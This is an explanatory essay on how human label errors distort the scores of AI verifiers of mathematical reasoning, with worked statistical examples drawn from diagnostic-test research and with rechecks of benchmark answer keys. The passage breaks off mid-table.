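# Scoring automated verifiers when the human error labels may be less accurate than the verifier

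## How are verifiers scored against human labels, and where does the circle arise?

A verifier is a program, usually a language model, that judges whether a piece of reasoning or code is correct and often identifies where it first goes wrong. Developers use verifiers to reward or penalize the reasoning of other models during training, to pick the best of many candidate solutions, and to help people review proofs. They can't rely on checking final answers alone, because a proof has no final answer to look up and a calculation can reach the right number through a false step. This happens often on hard problems. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts read model-written solutions to mathematics problems and found errors in 51.8% of the solutions that reached the right answer in the hardest group.

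Researchers score a verifier by comparing its verdicts with a reference, which in most published tests is a set of labels written by people. A step label marks a single step of a solution as correct or incorrect. The human label can differ from the true label, which is whether the step is actually correct.

### One solution, three verdicts

One problem in the ProcessBench test set is to find the whole number n, from 0 to 180, for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small language model's solution begins, in paraphrase, like this:

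1. The cosine function repeats every 360°.
2. 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

The third step is wrong. At θ = 30°, its identity would make cos 30° equal to cos 150°, but the two have opposite signs. The correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ, and the answer to the problem is 152. The human label for this solution is 2 because the dataset counts steps from zero.

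*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests three kinds of verdict a verifier can give on such a solution: a judgment of the whole solution as right or wrong, a label for every step, and the location of the first error. A verifier can get some of these right and others wrong. For example, if it flags steps 2, 3 and 4, its overall verdict of "wrong" is correct and its step labels are partly correct, but its location of the first error is wrong because the subtraction in step 2 is fine.

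Scoring the step labels requires deciding whether step 4 counts as an error. Its equation is true on its own, but the step carries forward a false result. Zheng and colleagues regard the correctness of anything after the first error as debatable, so they score only the first error. Pandit and colleagues count every step that rests on an earlier mistake as incorrect. Under their rule, the errors in the example are steps 3 and 4, and the usual measures are as follows.

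- Recall is the share of errors that the verifier finds. It flagged both, so recall is 2/2, or 1.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. Two of three flags were, so precision is 2/3.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.8.

A real test adds up the counts over many solutions before it computes the rates.

ProcessBench also reports a score called F1 but calculates it differently. Zheng and colleagues split the solutions into those with a labeled error and those without. The verifier must name the exact step the annotators named in the first group and report that no step is wrong in the second. The benchmark's F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. Pandit and colleagues use the same formula but call it Balanced F1 to avoid confusion. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a verifier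 cannot score well by approving everything. On Hard2Verify, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, passed 97.6% of the error-free solutions and located the first error in 1.3% of the flawed ones. Its plain average is 49.4, while its Balanced F1 is 2.5.

### How people make the labels

All of these scores depend on the labels, and three well-known datasets show how people produce them. The oldest is PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected at OpenAI to train verifiers and described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions. Labelers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution. They marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative step. The neutral label was for ambiguous steps, which users of the data could then count as right or wrong. To qualify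 for the main phase, labelers had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on a 30-question screening test. The researchers also mixed check questions into the regular work and removed labelers whose quality slipped. They dropped a label from the training data if the labeler could not complete the task.

ProcessBench has 3,400 cases from four collections of problems, which range from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. Its annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an examination for the job. They still hesitated over harder problems they were unsure how to solve, and Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution. If they did not all name the same step, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded solutions on which no three of the five agreed,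 about 30% of the total.

Under this rule, some surviving labels are majority verdicts. Among flawed solutions in the hardest group, 26.6% needed all five annotators, so two of the five had disagreed with the final label. The discarded solutions are also not a random sample. Zheng and colleagues concede that these may have exceeded the annotators' abilities, and that wrong labels may remain, particularly on olympiad-level problems. Discarding contested cases probably makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the cases that could have shown a verifier to be better than the annotators.

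Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research kept the hard cases and put more work into each. Their dataset, Hard2Verify, contains 1,860 steps from 200 responses that three leading models of 2025 wrote to recent competition problems. The 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, worked more than 500 hours in total, or about two and a half hours per response. After one round of annotation, reviewers resolved disagreements over three rounds of review, so a disputed step stays in the dataset with whatever label they settled on. The annotators could also consult the internet, mathematical software and language models, so the labels are not purely human.

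### The circle

In all three datasets, the annotators' labels define what counts as an error. Let Y be the set of steps that the annotators marked as wrong and Ŷ the set that the verifier flags. A false alarm is any step in Ŷ that is not in Y. If a verifier flags a wrong step that every annotator missed, its correct finding counts as a false alarm, while a verifier that misses the same step loses nothing. Conversely, if the annotators marked a sound step as wrong, a verifier gains by flagging it too. The highest possible score goes to a verifier that reproduces the annotators' verdicts, including their mistakes, so no verifier can score as better than the annotators. The test is circular because it is meant to measure how well a verifier finds errors, but it defines an error as whatever the annotators marked.

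Annotation mistakes can lower either of the two accuracies that ProcessBench combines into its F1 score. If the annotators marked a flawed solution as correct, a verifier that finds the flaw loses accuracy on the "correct" group. If they marked a later error and missed an earlier one, a verifier that names the earlier step loses accuracy on the "erroneous" group. As a safeguard, ProcessBench discards any solution that has a wrong final answer but no error found by the annotators, since they must have missed something. Such cases made up less than 1% of the total and came mostly from the olympiad-level problems. The safeguard doesn't catch missed errors in solutions that reach the right answer through a bad step, because the final answer doesn't reveal the mistake.

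The same circle arises when researchers screen labelers against labels the researchers made themselves. A PRM800K applicant who rightly flagged an error in a step that the researchers had labeled correct would have earned no credit for it and might have lost marks.

Later work adopts the definition along with the data. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), a study of how to make verifiers more or less strict, tests them on ProcessBench and Hard2Verify. It calls a verifier's mistake "over-critical" when the verifier rejects a step in a fully correct solution, and in practice "fully correct" means that the annotators marked no error. Some of the strictness that such a study tries to correct could therefore come from verifiers catching real errors that the annotators missed.

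### The circle in a prompt

The assumption is usually implicit, but Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) wrote it out as an instruction in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. Their verifier rewrites a proof as small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary mathematical language, and then checks the modules one at a time. For their hardest test, they took research-level proofs with known errors from a project that had just paid for extensive expert review.

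*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes that project. Four AI systems attempted ten unpublished research problems, and two or three specialists refereed each of the 39 solutions much as they would a journal submission. The referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit for rejection.

Barkallah and colleagues dropped one system's solutions, which each had many errors. They kept a remaining solution only if all its referees asked for major revisions or all called it essentially flawless. That left 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed. A language model merged the referee reports into a list of 24 distinct errors, each with a quoted passage and a description of the defect.

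A second call to a language model, acting as judge, receives the proof, the referees' errors and the errors that the verifier reported. Its prompt describes the referees' errors as the real ones, to be treated "as correct and complete". The judge has to state the core of each referee's error in a sentence, and may count a match only if the verifier identified that same defect, not if it merely flagged the right part of the proof. A reported error that matches none of the referees' errors counts as a false positive. Scored this way, a single run of the new verifier found 66% of the referees' errors at a precision of 77%. A language model that read the whole proof, without the modules, found 54% at a precision of 76%.

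We can reasonably assume that the errors specialists took the trouble to describe are "correct", but assuming that their lists are "complete" is a much stronger assumption, and the way the benchmark was built does little to support it. The referees' task was to judge a solution, and a referee who has found one fatal gap has little reason to list the rest. Two referees can also agree on a rating without finding the same defects. Abouzaid and colleagues report on one solution (not among the 16, since its ratings differed) in which one referee's concerns were about exposition, mainly statements that were hard to understand. The other referee rated it essentially flawless, but noticed a passage describing the proof strategy that was "at worst simply a false description".

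Barkallah and colleagues make the opposite assumption in another test in the same paper, which uses 100 mathematics papers whose authors later announced a correction. They point out that those authors may not have known of, or mentioned, every error, so an unmatched report may be a real find and the measured precision is only a lower bound. For the refereed proofs, they hold that the list of errors is complete and that false positives can therefore be counted directly. Two or three careful referees surely catch more than a revision note records, but they may also miss errors, so it is safer to read the 77% as another lower bound.

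They checked the judge by hand on eight reports that it had matched to an error a referee had found, and agreed with it on six. The check included no unmatched reports, where errors that the referees overlooked would appear.

### Agreeing with people and being right

Whether a verifier agrees with people and whether it is right are separate questions that are easily confused. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, distinguishes them more carefully than most papers. A human reviewer checked 64 model-assisted error annotations and agreed in 57 cases on whether the answer contained a definite error. The paper presents such figures as measures of agreement "rather than annotation accuracy" and adds that the reviewer could see the original annotations during the review.

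Sometimes agreement with the human labels is what we want to measure, because what counts as an error is partly a convention, and the people who set the convention are the authority on it. Under the Hard2Verify guidelines, a claim that lacks adequate support is incorrect. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), who had physicists label model-written solutions for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, do not count a plausible claim as false merely because its justification is incomplete. A verifier can therefore lose marks under one rule but not the other without making a mathematical mistake. But whether cos 30° equals cos 150° is not a matter of convention, and for errors of that sort agreement with the labels is only a proxy for correctness.

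How well human labels stand in for the truth depends first on the kind of verdict. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on the exact step of the first error only 43% of the time, or 64% if neighboring steps count as agreement. When two careful annotators name different first errors, at least one of them is wrong, so a verifier's agreement with either is weak evidence that the verifier is right. Low agreement is therefore enough to disqualify a label as a stand-in for the truth. Even labels with high agreement can be wrong, because annotators can all miss the same error.

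How much label errors distort a verifier's score also depends on how accurate the verifier is compared with its graders. Suppose that 2% of the labels in a test are wrong and that a verifier disagrees with 40% of the labels. The verifier must be wrong on at least 38% of the items, so counting every disagreement as its mistake does little harm. Many verifiers in the Hard2Verify study were probably in this position. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted 63% of the steps that annotators had marked as wrong. Pandit and colleagues examined some of these disagreements and concluded that the verifier was too lenient. In one, the solution claimed that an identity between polynomials held in general after establishing it at only one point. The annotator's note points out this error, so a reader can confirm that the verifier was wrong to accept the step.

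The inference weakens as the disagreements become fewer, and it is weakest where the verifier rejects a step that people accepted. GPT-5, the strongest verifier in that study, rejected 5.65% of the steps that annotators had marked correct, or about 61 of 1,080. Each rejection lowers its score, whether it is pedantic, rests on a misreading, or catches an error that people missed over four rounds. Such rejections can be right. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports that a numerical check on mathematical statements translated into a formal language flagged 41 statements that one dataset had labeled correct, and expert review found real defects in all 41.

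## What happens to the score of a verifier that is better than its graders?

A verifier that is better than its graders loses marks for every mistake they made, and a worse verifier that repeats those mistakes can score higher. The arithmetic comes mostly from medicine, where researchers often have to score a new test against an older, imperfect one. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, a paper on medical devices, describes the same problem, which is most troublesome when a new device is supposed to be a large improvement on the old one.

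*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A study scored chest CT scans against a single PCR test per patient. The scans were positive for 97% of the patients with a positive PCR test, but negative for only 25% of those with a negative one. PCR tests can miss early infections, so some of the scans counted as false alarms may have detected real cases. The study acknowledged that it may have underestimated how well scans identify uninfected people.

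### When people and verifier err independently

In the simplest case, a verifier either flags a whole solution as flawed or passes it. Let p be the share of solutions that are truly flawed. Human graders flag a share h₁ of the flawed solutions and a share h₀ of the sound ones, so h₁ is their recall and h₀ is their false-flag rate. The verifier's corresponding rates are v₁ and v₀.

Assume for now that the two err independently given the true label. This means that the verifier is as likely to catch a flaw that the humans missed as one that they caught, and as likely to flag a sound solution that they passed as one that they wrongly flagged. The share of all solutions that both flag is then

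both = p·h₁·v₁ + (1 − p)·h₀·v₀

and the verifier's apparent scores, meaning its scores against the human labels, are

apparent recall = both / (p·h₁ + (1 − p)·h₀)

apparent precision = both / (p·v₁ + (1 − p)·v₀)

*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives the same recall formula for medical tests, where recall is called sensitivity. The precision formula divides the same overlap by the verifier's flags instead of the humans' flags.

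For a perfect verifier, v₁ is 1 and v₀ is 0. Its apparent recall then equals the humans' true precision, and its apparent precision equals h₁, the humans' true recall. Swapping precision and recall doesn't change F1, so the perfect verifier's apparent F1 equals the humans' true F1.

The precision formula also puts a ceiling on apparent precision. Humans confirm a share h₁ of the verifier's correct flags and a share h₀ of its false ones, so apparent precision is an average of h₁ and h₀, weighted by the shares of flags that are correct and false. If people catch 80% of flaws and rarely flag sound work, a verifier whose errors are independent of theirs cannot have an apparent precision above 80%, except by chance in the sample.

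The loss also depends on how common flaws are. Suppose that humans catch 80% of flaws and wrongly flag 5% of sound solutions. If 30% of the solutions are flawed, a perfect verifier has an apparent F1 of 83.5%. If only 5% are flawed, the same verifier and graders produce an apparent F1 of 58.2%. In 1,000 solutions with this lower flaw rate, the humans correctly flag 40 flawed solutions and wrongly flag about 48 sound ones, so more than half of the solutions labeled as flawed in the benchmark are sound.

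*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) simulated this effect for a classifier that is right on 80% of the items in each of two classes. When the reference labels are right on 90% of each class and 10% of the items are positive, the classifier's apparent recall is 50% instead of 80%.

### A perfect verifier and one that copies its graders

Independent errors lower a verifier's score, but an error it shares with the human graders counts as a success. Suppose 300 of 1,000 solutions are flawed. The graders catch 240 of the flawed solutions and wrongly flag 35 of the 700 sound ones. Verifier A makes no errors, while Verifier B mostly repeats the graders' verdicts, including the wrong ones.

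| Group of solutions | Number | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, and humans caught the flaw | 240 | 240 | 230 |
| Flawed, but humans missed the flaw | 60 | 60 | 5 |
| Sound, but humans flagged it | 35 | 0 | 25 |
| Sound, and humans passed it | 665 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 265 |

A benchmark uses only the human labels. It counts 275 solutions as flawed (240 + 35), and it scores the first row like the third and the second like the fourth. It counts the 60 errors that A found and the graders missed as false alarms, and it counts 35 misses against A on solutions that contain no error. It also counts B's 25 false flags in the third row as correct.

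| | A, true | A, apparent | B, true | B, apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 87.3% | 78.3% | 92.7% |
| Precision | 100% | 80.0% | 88.7% | 96.2% |
| F1 | 100% | 83.5% | 83.2% | 94.4% |

The ranking reverses. B is no better than the humans, whose true F1 is 83.5%, but it scores almost 11 points higher than A, the perfect verifier. ProcessBench's formula, the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the two labeled groups, also reverses the ranking, giving A 89.4% and B 95.6%.

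Shared errors account for all of B's advantage. If a verifier had B's true recall and precision but erred independently of the humans, the formulas predict that the humans would confirm about 190 of its 265 flags, for an apparent F1 of 70.2%. The humans actually confirmed 255 of B's flags, which raises the score by 24 points. No verifier with independent errors could score higher than A on these solutions, because the highest apparent F1 possible under the formulas is 83.5%.

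*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* contains a similar calculation. Its hypothetical reference test detects half of all infections and has no false positives, while the new test detects 80% of infections. If the two tests err independently, the new test's apparent recall is also 80%, because the infections in the reference are a representative sample of all infections. If the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, the apparent recall rises to 96%, because the reference then consists largely of infections that are easy for the new test to detect. In a more extreme case from Foody, a classifier no better than a coin toss can score fairly high on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a common summary of accuracy, if its errors coincide with enough of the reference's errors.

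Grader errors distort a comparison between two verifiers more when one verifier shares those errors more than the other does. In the simulations of *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference usually distorted the difference between two tests' recall only modestly. Strong bias arose only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not, as with B and A. A benchmark may therefore rank similar verifiers quite well but misrank a new one that doesn't make the mistakes human graders make.

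Corrected labels have changed rankings in practice, though the clearest cases come from outside proof checking. *RePOPE* (2025) relabeled POPE, a test of whether models that read images report objects that are not there. Some models with the best F1 scores on the old labels, such as InternVL2.5-8B, dropped to the bottom of the ranking on the new ones. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a study of ordinary classification tests, warned that where label errors are common, developers who choose a model by its accuracy on the original labels are more likely to pick one that isn't the best. Both papers show that realistic amounts of label error can reverse rankings, but neither shows how often this happens with verifiers.

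### Why the errors are probably shared

Sherwin considers independence reasonable if the two tests work by different mechanisms, such as a scan and a clinical examination. Human graders and verifiers don't differ in that way, since both read the same text and can be misled by a confident "clearly" or lose track of a long case analysis. Many verifiers have also learned from human labels. A verifier trained on PRM800K, for example, was trained directly to predict what PRM800K's labelers would say.

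Some evidence from other tasks suggests that people and models struggle with the same items. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), people and language models graded answers to riddles. When two model judges disagreed about an answer, the human graders also disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times the rate on the other answers. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) argues more generally that labeling errors depend on the item, the annotator and the circumstances, and so are not random noise.

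Graders who find the same items hard may still make different errors if there are many ways to be wrong. Two graders who both misjudge where a proof first fails may name different steps. But if the verdict is just "flawed" or "sound", there is only one way to be wrong, so any two graders who err on the same item give the same wrong answer. A test of overall verdicts is therefore more exposed to shared errors than a test of where the proof first fails.

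Letting graders use language models, as Hard2Verify's annotators were allowed to do, could make the score even less reliable, because a verifier built on a similar model might share errors with the labels it is scored against. Models do tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine model judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

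A sufficiently strong model, however, may avoid many of the errors that people make. *The Shared Word*, a 2026 test on Dutch word puzzles, collected three human judgments for each of 200 items. Most models did better on the items that more people got right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three people got wrong, while Aya Expanse 32B, a much weaker model, solved 17.8%. How far a verifier shares human errors therefore has to be measured for each verifier, and the answer may change as models improve.

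### Can agreement with people prove superhuman accuracy?

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) proposed a way to show, using only the annotators' labels, that a classifier is more accurate than its annotators. Their method puts a lower bound on the classifier's true accuracy and an upper bound on the average annotator's. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the classifier must be more accurate than the average annotator.

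The lower bound is the rate at which the classifier agrees with the combined human label, such as a majority vote. By the theorem, this rate can't exceed the classifier's true accuracy if, on the items where the human label is wrong, the classifier gives the true label more often than any particular wrong label.

The proof splits the items by whether the human label is right. Where it is right, the classifier agrees with it exactly when the classifier is also right, so those items add equally to agreement and to accuracy. Where the human label is wrong, the classifier agrees only if it repeats the mistake. By assumption, it does so less often than it gives the true label, so those items add less to agreement than to accuracy.

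For verdicts of "flawed" or "sound", we can say exactly when the bound holds, because a verifier that departs from a wrong human label must be right:

accuracy − agreement = (share of items where only the verifier is right) − (share where both are wrong)

The bound holds if the verifier is right on at least half of the items the humans mislabeled, and fails otherwise. In the example, the humans mislabeled 95 solutions, missing 60 flaws and flagging 35 sound solutions. Verifier A is right on all 95. It agrees with the humans on 90.5% of the solutions and its true accuracy is 100%, so the bound holds but is not very informative.

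Verifier B is right on only 15 of the 95 solutions that the humans mislabeled. It caught 5 of the flaws they missed and passed 10 of the sound solutions they flagged. Its agreement with the humans, supposedly a lower bound on its accuracy, is 97.0%, but its true accuracy is 90.5%. The 6.5-point gap matches the formula: (80 shared errors − 15 solutions on which only B is right) / 1,000.

The upper bound on the annotators' accuracy comes from how often they agree with each other. Xu and colleagues assume that one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. The probability that two annotators are both right is then at least the product of their accuracies, and they agree at least as often as they are both right. The annotators' average accuracy is therefore at most the square root of their average agreement over all pairs, including each annotator's perfect agreement with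 themselves.

The two bounds together could wrongly certify B as more accurate than the average grader. Suppose that three graders, each 90.5% accurate, produced the human labels by majority vote, and that each pair agreed on 90% of the solutions. The upper bound on their average accuracy is √((3 × 1 + 6 × 0.9) / 9), or 96.6%. B's agreement rate is higher, at 97.0%, so before any allowance for sampling error, the method would certify B even though B is also 90.5% accurate.

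Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions on tasks with a known answer. Ten online workers looked at 100 generated images and named the most common color or shape among 20 to 40 objects. Image-recognition models did the same by detecting and counting the objects. On the images that people got wrong, the models always identified the most common color. For shape, the stronger model was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%.

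The assumption therefore held in every case, but the test was favorable to it. A program that detects and counts objects is unlikely to repeat a person's miscount, and even so the weaker model passed only narrowly on shapes. The researchers then applied the method to two language benchmarks with human labels. SemBERT, for example, agreed with the combined labels on 91.9% of the items in a test of logical entailment between sentences, while the upper bound for the average annotator was 90.4%. The researchers reported 99.99% confidence that it outperformed people, but that figure accounts only for sampling error. Nobody could check the assumption on these benchmarks, and it is less safe for a model that learned the task from labels made by similar annotators.

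The researchers recommend collecting a small set of true labels to check the assumptions where possible. For a verifier, this means finding solutions that the graders got wrong and counting how often the verifier got them right. This is good advice, but anyone who can follow it has a better reference than the graders. An expert review of only the items on which the verifier and the graders disagree would not be enough, because B's 80 shared errors are all on items where the two agree. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) notes this limitation in its own review of disagreements.

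### Correcting for known human error rates

If we know how often the graders err, we can try to correct the verifier's score for their errors. Sherwin worked out such a correction because researchers had scored a brain scan for dementia with Lewy bodies against diagnostic criteria known to identify only 83% of cases and to correctly rule out the disease in 95% of people without it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives the same correction for model judges as a pair of equations.

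Let M be the number of the verifier's flags that humans confirmed and R the number that they rejected. Let x be the unknown number of its flags on truly flawed solutions and y the number on sound ones. If the errors are independent given the true label, then on average

M = h₁·x + h₀·y

R = (1 − h₁)·x + (1 − h₀)·y

These are two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

x = ((1 − h₀)·M − h₀·R) / (h₁ − h₀)

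y = (h₁·R − (1 − h₁)·M) / (h₁ − h₀)

The number of flawed solutions can be estimated in the same way from the number that humans flagged. In the example, h₁ is 0.8, h₀ is 0.05, and the humans flagged 275 of 1,000 solutions. The estimate is (275 − 0.05 × 1,000) / (0.8 − 0.05) = 300, which is the true number.

For verifier A, humans confirmed 240 flags and rejected 60. The correction gives x = (0.95 × 240 − 0.05 × 60) / 0.75 = 300 correct flags and y = (0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 240) / 0.75 = 0 false flags, which matches A's perfect record even though the human labels are wrong on 95 solutions.

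*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) simulated an equivalent correction for a new test that was right on 90% of both sick and healthy patients. The reference correctly identified only 80% of the sick patients and 70% of the healthy ones. With samples of more than about 200 patients, the correction recovered the new test's true rates. A reference that is less accurate than the test can therefore still be useful, as long as its errors are independent of the test's errors and their rates are known.

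Humans confirmed 255 of verifier B's flags and rejected 10. The same formulas give x = 322 flaws caught and y = −57 sound solutions wrongly flagged. Both values are impossible, because there are only 300 flaws and a count can't be negative.

These impossible numbers mean that an assumption is false. If B's errors were independent, the humans would have confirmed at most about 80% of its 265 flags, or 212. They confirmed 255, which is more than six standard deviations higher and can't plausibly be explained by chance. Either the human error rates are wrong or the verifier and the humans share errors, and in this case we know the cause is shared errors.

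An impossible result is not always a clear sign of correlated errors. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues show that rare conditions can produce impossible values even if the errors are independent. They applied the correction to a study of two devices for detecting tooth decay and obtained recalls of 104% and 109%. This kind of decay was rare, affecting about 6% of the teeth. Sherwin's second worked example also produces an impossible value. It reports that the corrected test clears 100% of healthy patients, but the formula gives 101.5% for the same numbers.

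A milder overlap with the humans' errors is more dangerous because it can go unnoticed. Suppose that verifier C has the same true record as B, with 235 flaws caught and 30 false flags, but overlaps less with the humans. It flags 200 of the flaws that they caught and 35 of those that they missed. It also flags 10 of the sound solutions that they wrongly flagged and 20 others. Humans therefore confirm 210 of its flags and reject 55. The correction gives 262 flaws caught and about 3 false flags, which looks reasonable. But C's true F1 is 83.2%, while its uncorrected F1 is 77.8% and its corrected F1 is 92.9%. The correction turns an underestimate of about 5 points into an overestimate of almost 10.

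C also shows that the certifying theorem requires less than independence. C is right on 60 of the 95 solutions that the humans got wrong, so the theorem's condition holds, and C's 88.0% agreement with the humans is a lower bound on its true accuracy of 90.5%.

If we know the human error rates but don't assume independence, we can still calculate a range for each verifier's score. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) does this for medical tests. The humans confirmed 240 of A's flags. Since they wrongly flagged 35 solutions in all, at least 205 of the 240 must be real catches. They rejected A's other 60 flags, but anywhere from none to all of these could be real, because the humans missed 60 flaws. A therefore caught between 205 and 300 flaws, and the same reasoning gives between 220 and 250 for B. A's F1 is then between 68% and 100%, and B's is between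 78% and 88%. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the human labels which verifier is better, even if we know exactly how often the humans err.

### Where do the human error rates come from?

These calculations all took h₁ and h₀ as given. To estimate them, researchers need to compare the graders' labels with known true labels on a set of solutions. Choi and colleagues assume such a set, on which a further ruling has settled which outputs are correct. They show that having graders label more outputs outside this set doesn't eliminate the uncertainty from estimating h₁ and h₀. If the error rates are unknown, one human label per output generally isn't enough to determine a model's true accuracy. Statistical models can estimate error rates from the pattern of agreement among several graders, but the classic versions again assume independent errors.

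Error rates measured once, on easy or old material, may not hold for other material. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a model judge's error rates can depend on the material being judged, so they can't in general be carried over from one AI agent to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case where using the same rates for two models reversed their ranking. On a set of biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. A correction that used the same judge error rates for both put Gemma 33 points behind under one judge and 22 points behind under another, and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

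This happened because both judges were much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers than in Qwen's. The correction divides by h₁ − h₀, so a mistake in the rates distorts the result more as that difference shrinks. Fiedler studied model judges, but human graders may have the same problem. Graders who catch 80% of the errors in a weak model's solutions might catch far fewer in a stronger model's more polished work.

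Knowing only an upper limit on the graders' error rates still helps somewhat. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) derive bounds for labels from language models that apply equally to human labels. Suppose the graders flagged 275 of the 1,000 solutions, and we know only that they catch at least 80% of flaws and wrongly flag at most 5% of sound solutions. Then between 237 and 344 of the solutions are flawed. With no outside information about the graders' accuracy, the number could be anything from 0 to 1,000. Asking more models, or the same model more often, does not narrow this range, because Chen and colleagues allow the errors to be shared in any way.

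Which verifier scores higher can even depend on the assumed error rates. Suppose a benchmark's designers believed that their graders catch 97% of flaws and wrongly flag only 2% of sound solutions. The correction would then estimate that 268 solutions are flawed and give B an F1 of 98.5% and A an F1 of 86.7%, with no impossible numbers for either verifier. The human labels and the verifiers' flags fit this account as well as the true one, in which A is perfect. To tell the two accounts apart, the designers would need true labels for at least some of the solutions, from a reference more reliable than their graders.

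## How often do human references turn out to be wrong?

In 2026, several groups rechecked the reference answers of well-known benchmarks in mathematics, physics and other fields. Some found defects in more than a third of the questions, even though experts had written and reviewed them. These groups checked answer keys, which record one final answer per question, rather than step labels. But a wrong key distorts a verifier's score much as a wrong step label does. A verifier that approves a solution with the correct answer is marked wrong if the key records a different one.

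### Errors that expert review missed

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. A typical problem would take a specialist hours, and the hardest would take days. Each has a definite answer, often a whole number or a symbolic expression, which a program compares with the model's. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and other experts reviewed every one for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI also ran second reviews on a random subsample and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch reported that it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but assumed a rate of 10% to be conservative. On that basis, it estimated that 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time.

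In May 2026, Epoch announced on its benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores. In the version released on June 12, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The rate was similar in Tiers 1 to 3 (128 of 300 problems) and Tier 4, the hardest (19 of 50). The changelog gives only totals, without the reviewers' names or the number of AI flags they rejected.

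The gap between 1 in 20 and 42% is a rough measure of how much careful people can miss. If both reviews looked for the same kinds of error in similar problems, the earlier reviewers found only about one in eight of the errors. The comparison is loose, since the two reviews may have applied different standards. But even if the earlier reviewers found three times that share, their recall would be far below the 80% assumed for the graders in the examples above. Epoch called the errors "small but critical" in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A review of the general approach can easily miss one wrong sign in a long calculation, but that sign changes the final number and makes the answer key wrong.

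Epoch found that all the models scored higher on the corrected problems but ranked much as before. If every defect had caused the program to reject the correct answer, a perfect solver would have scored only 58% on the old version, and 62% on Tier 4. This makes older scores hard to interpret. In May 2026, Google's *AI co-mathematician* (2026) set a record on the uncorrected Tier 4 by solving 23 of 48 problems, or 48%. A month later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4. Part of that 40-point difference is due to the different system and part to the better problems, but we can't tell from the two scores alone how much each contributed.

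### Physics questions and their keys

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to find out why models were failing six physics benchmarks. The physicists sorted the apparent failures into three categories:

- a model error, where the question and key are sound and the model is wrong;
- a grader error, where the model is right but the program that compares its answer with the key rejects it;
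- a benchmark error, where the question or the key is defective.

Three of the benchmarks use exercises and examination questions from public sources. The reviewers attributed 148 of the 152 apparent failures on these to the benchmark or its grading program, and four to the model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 91 of the 148 cases, the program failed to recognize a correct answer. One program, for example, rejected a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key gave the same quantity as √6P/18. The other 57 cases were defects in the human reference. If the reviewers' rulings are right, at least 19% of the 300 questions from these three benchmarks were defective.

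The rates were higher on all three benchmarks whose questions were written by domain experts. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of advanced academic knowledge. CMT-Benchmark covers condensed matter theory, and CritPt has research-level problems from across physics.

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Defective question or key | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 of 100, all failed by the model | 13 | at least 13% |
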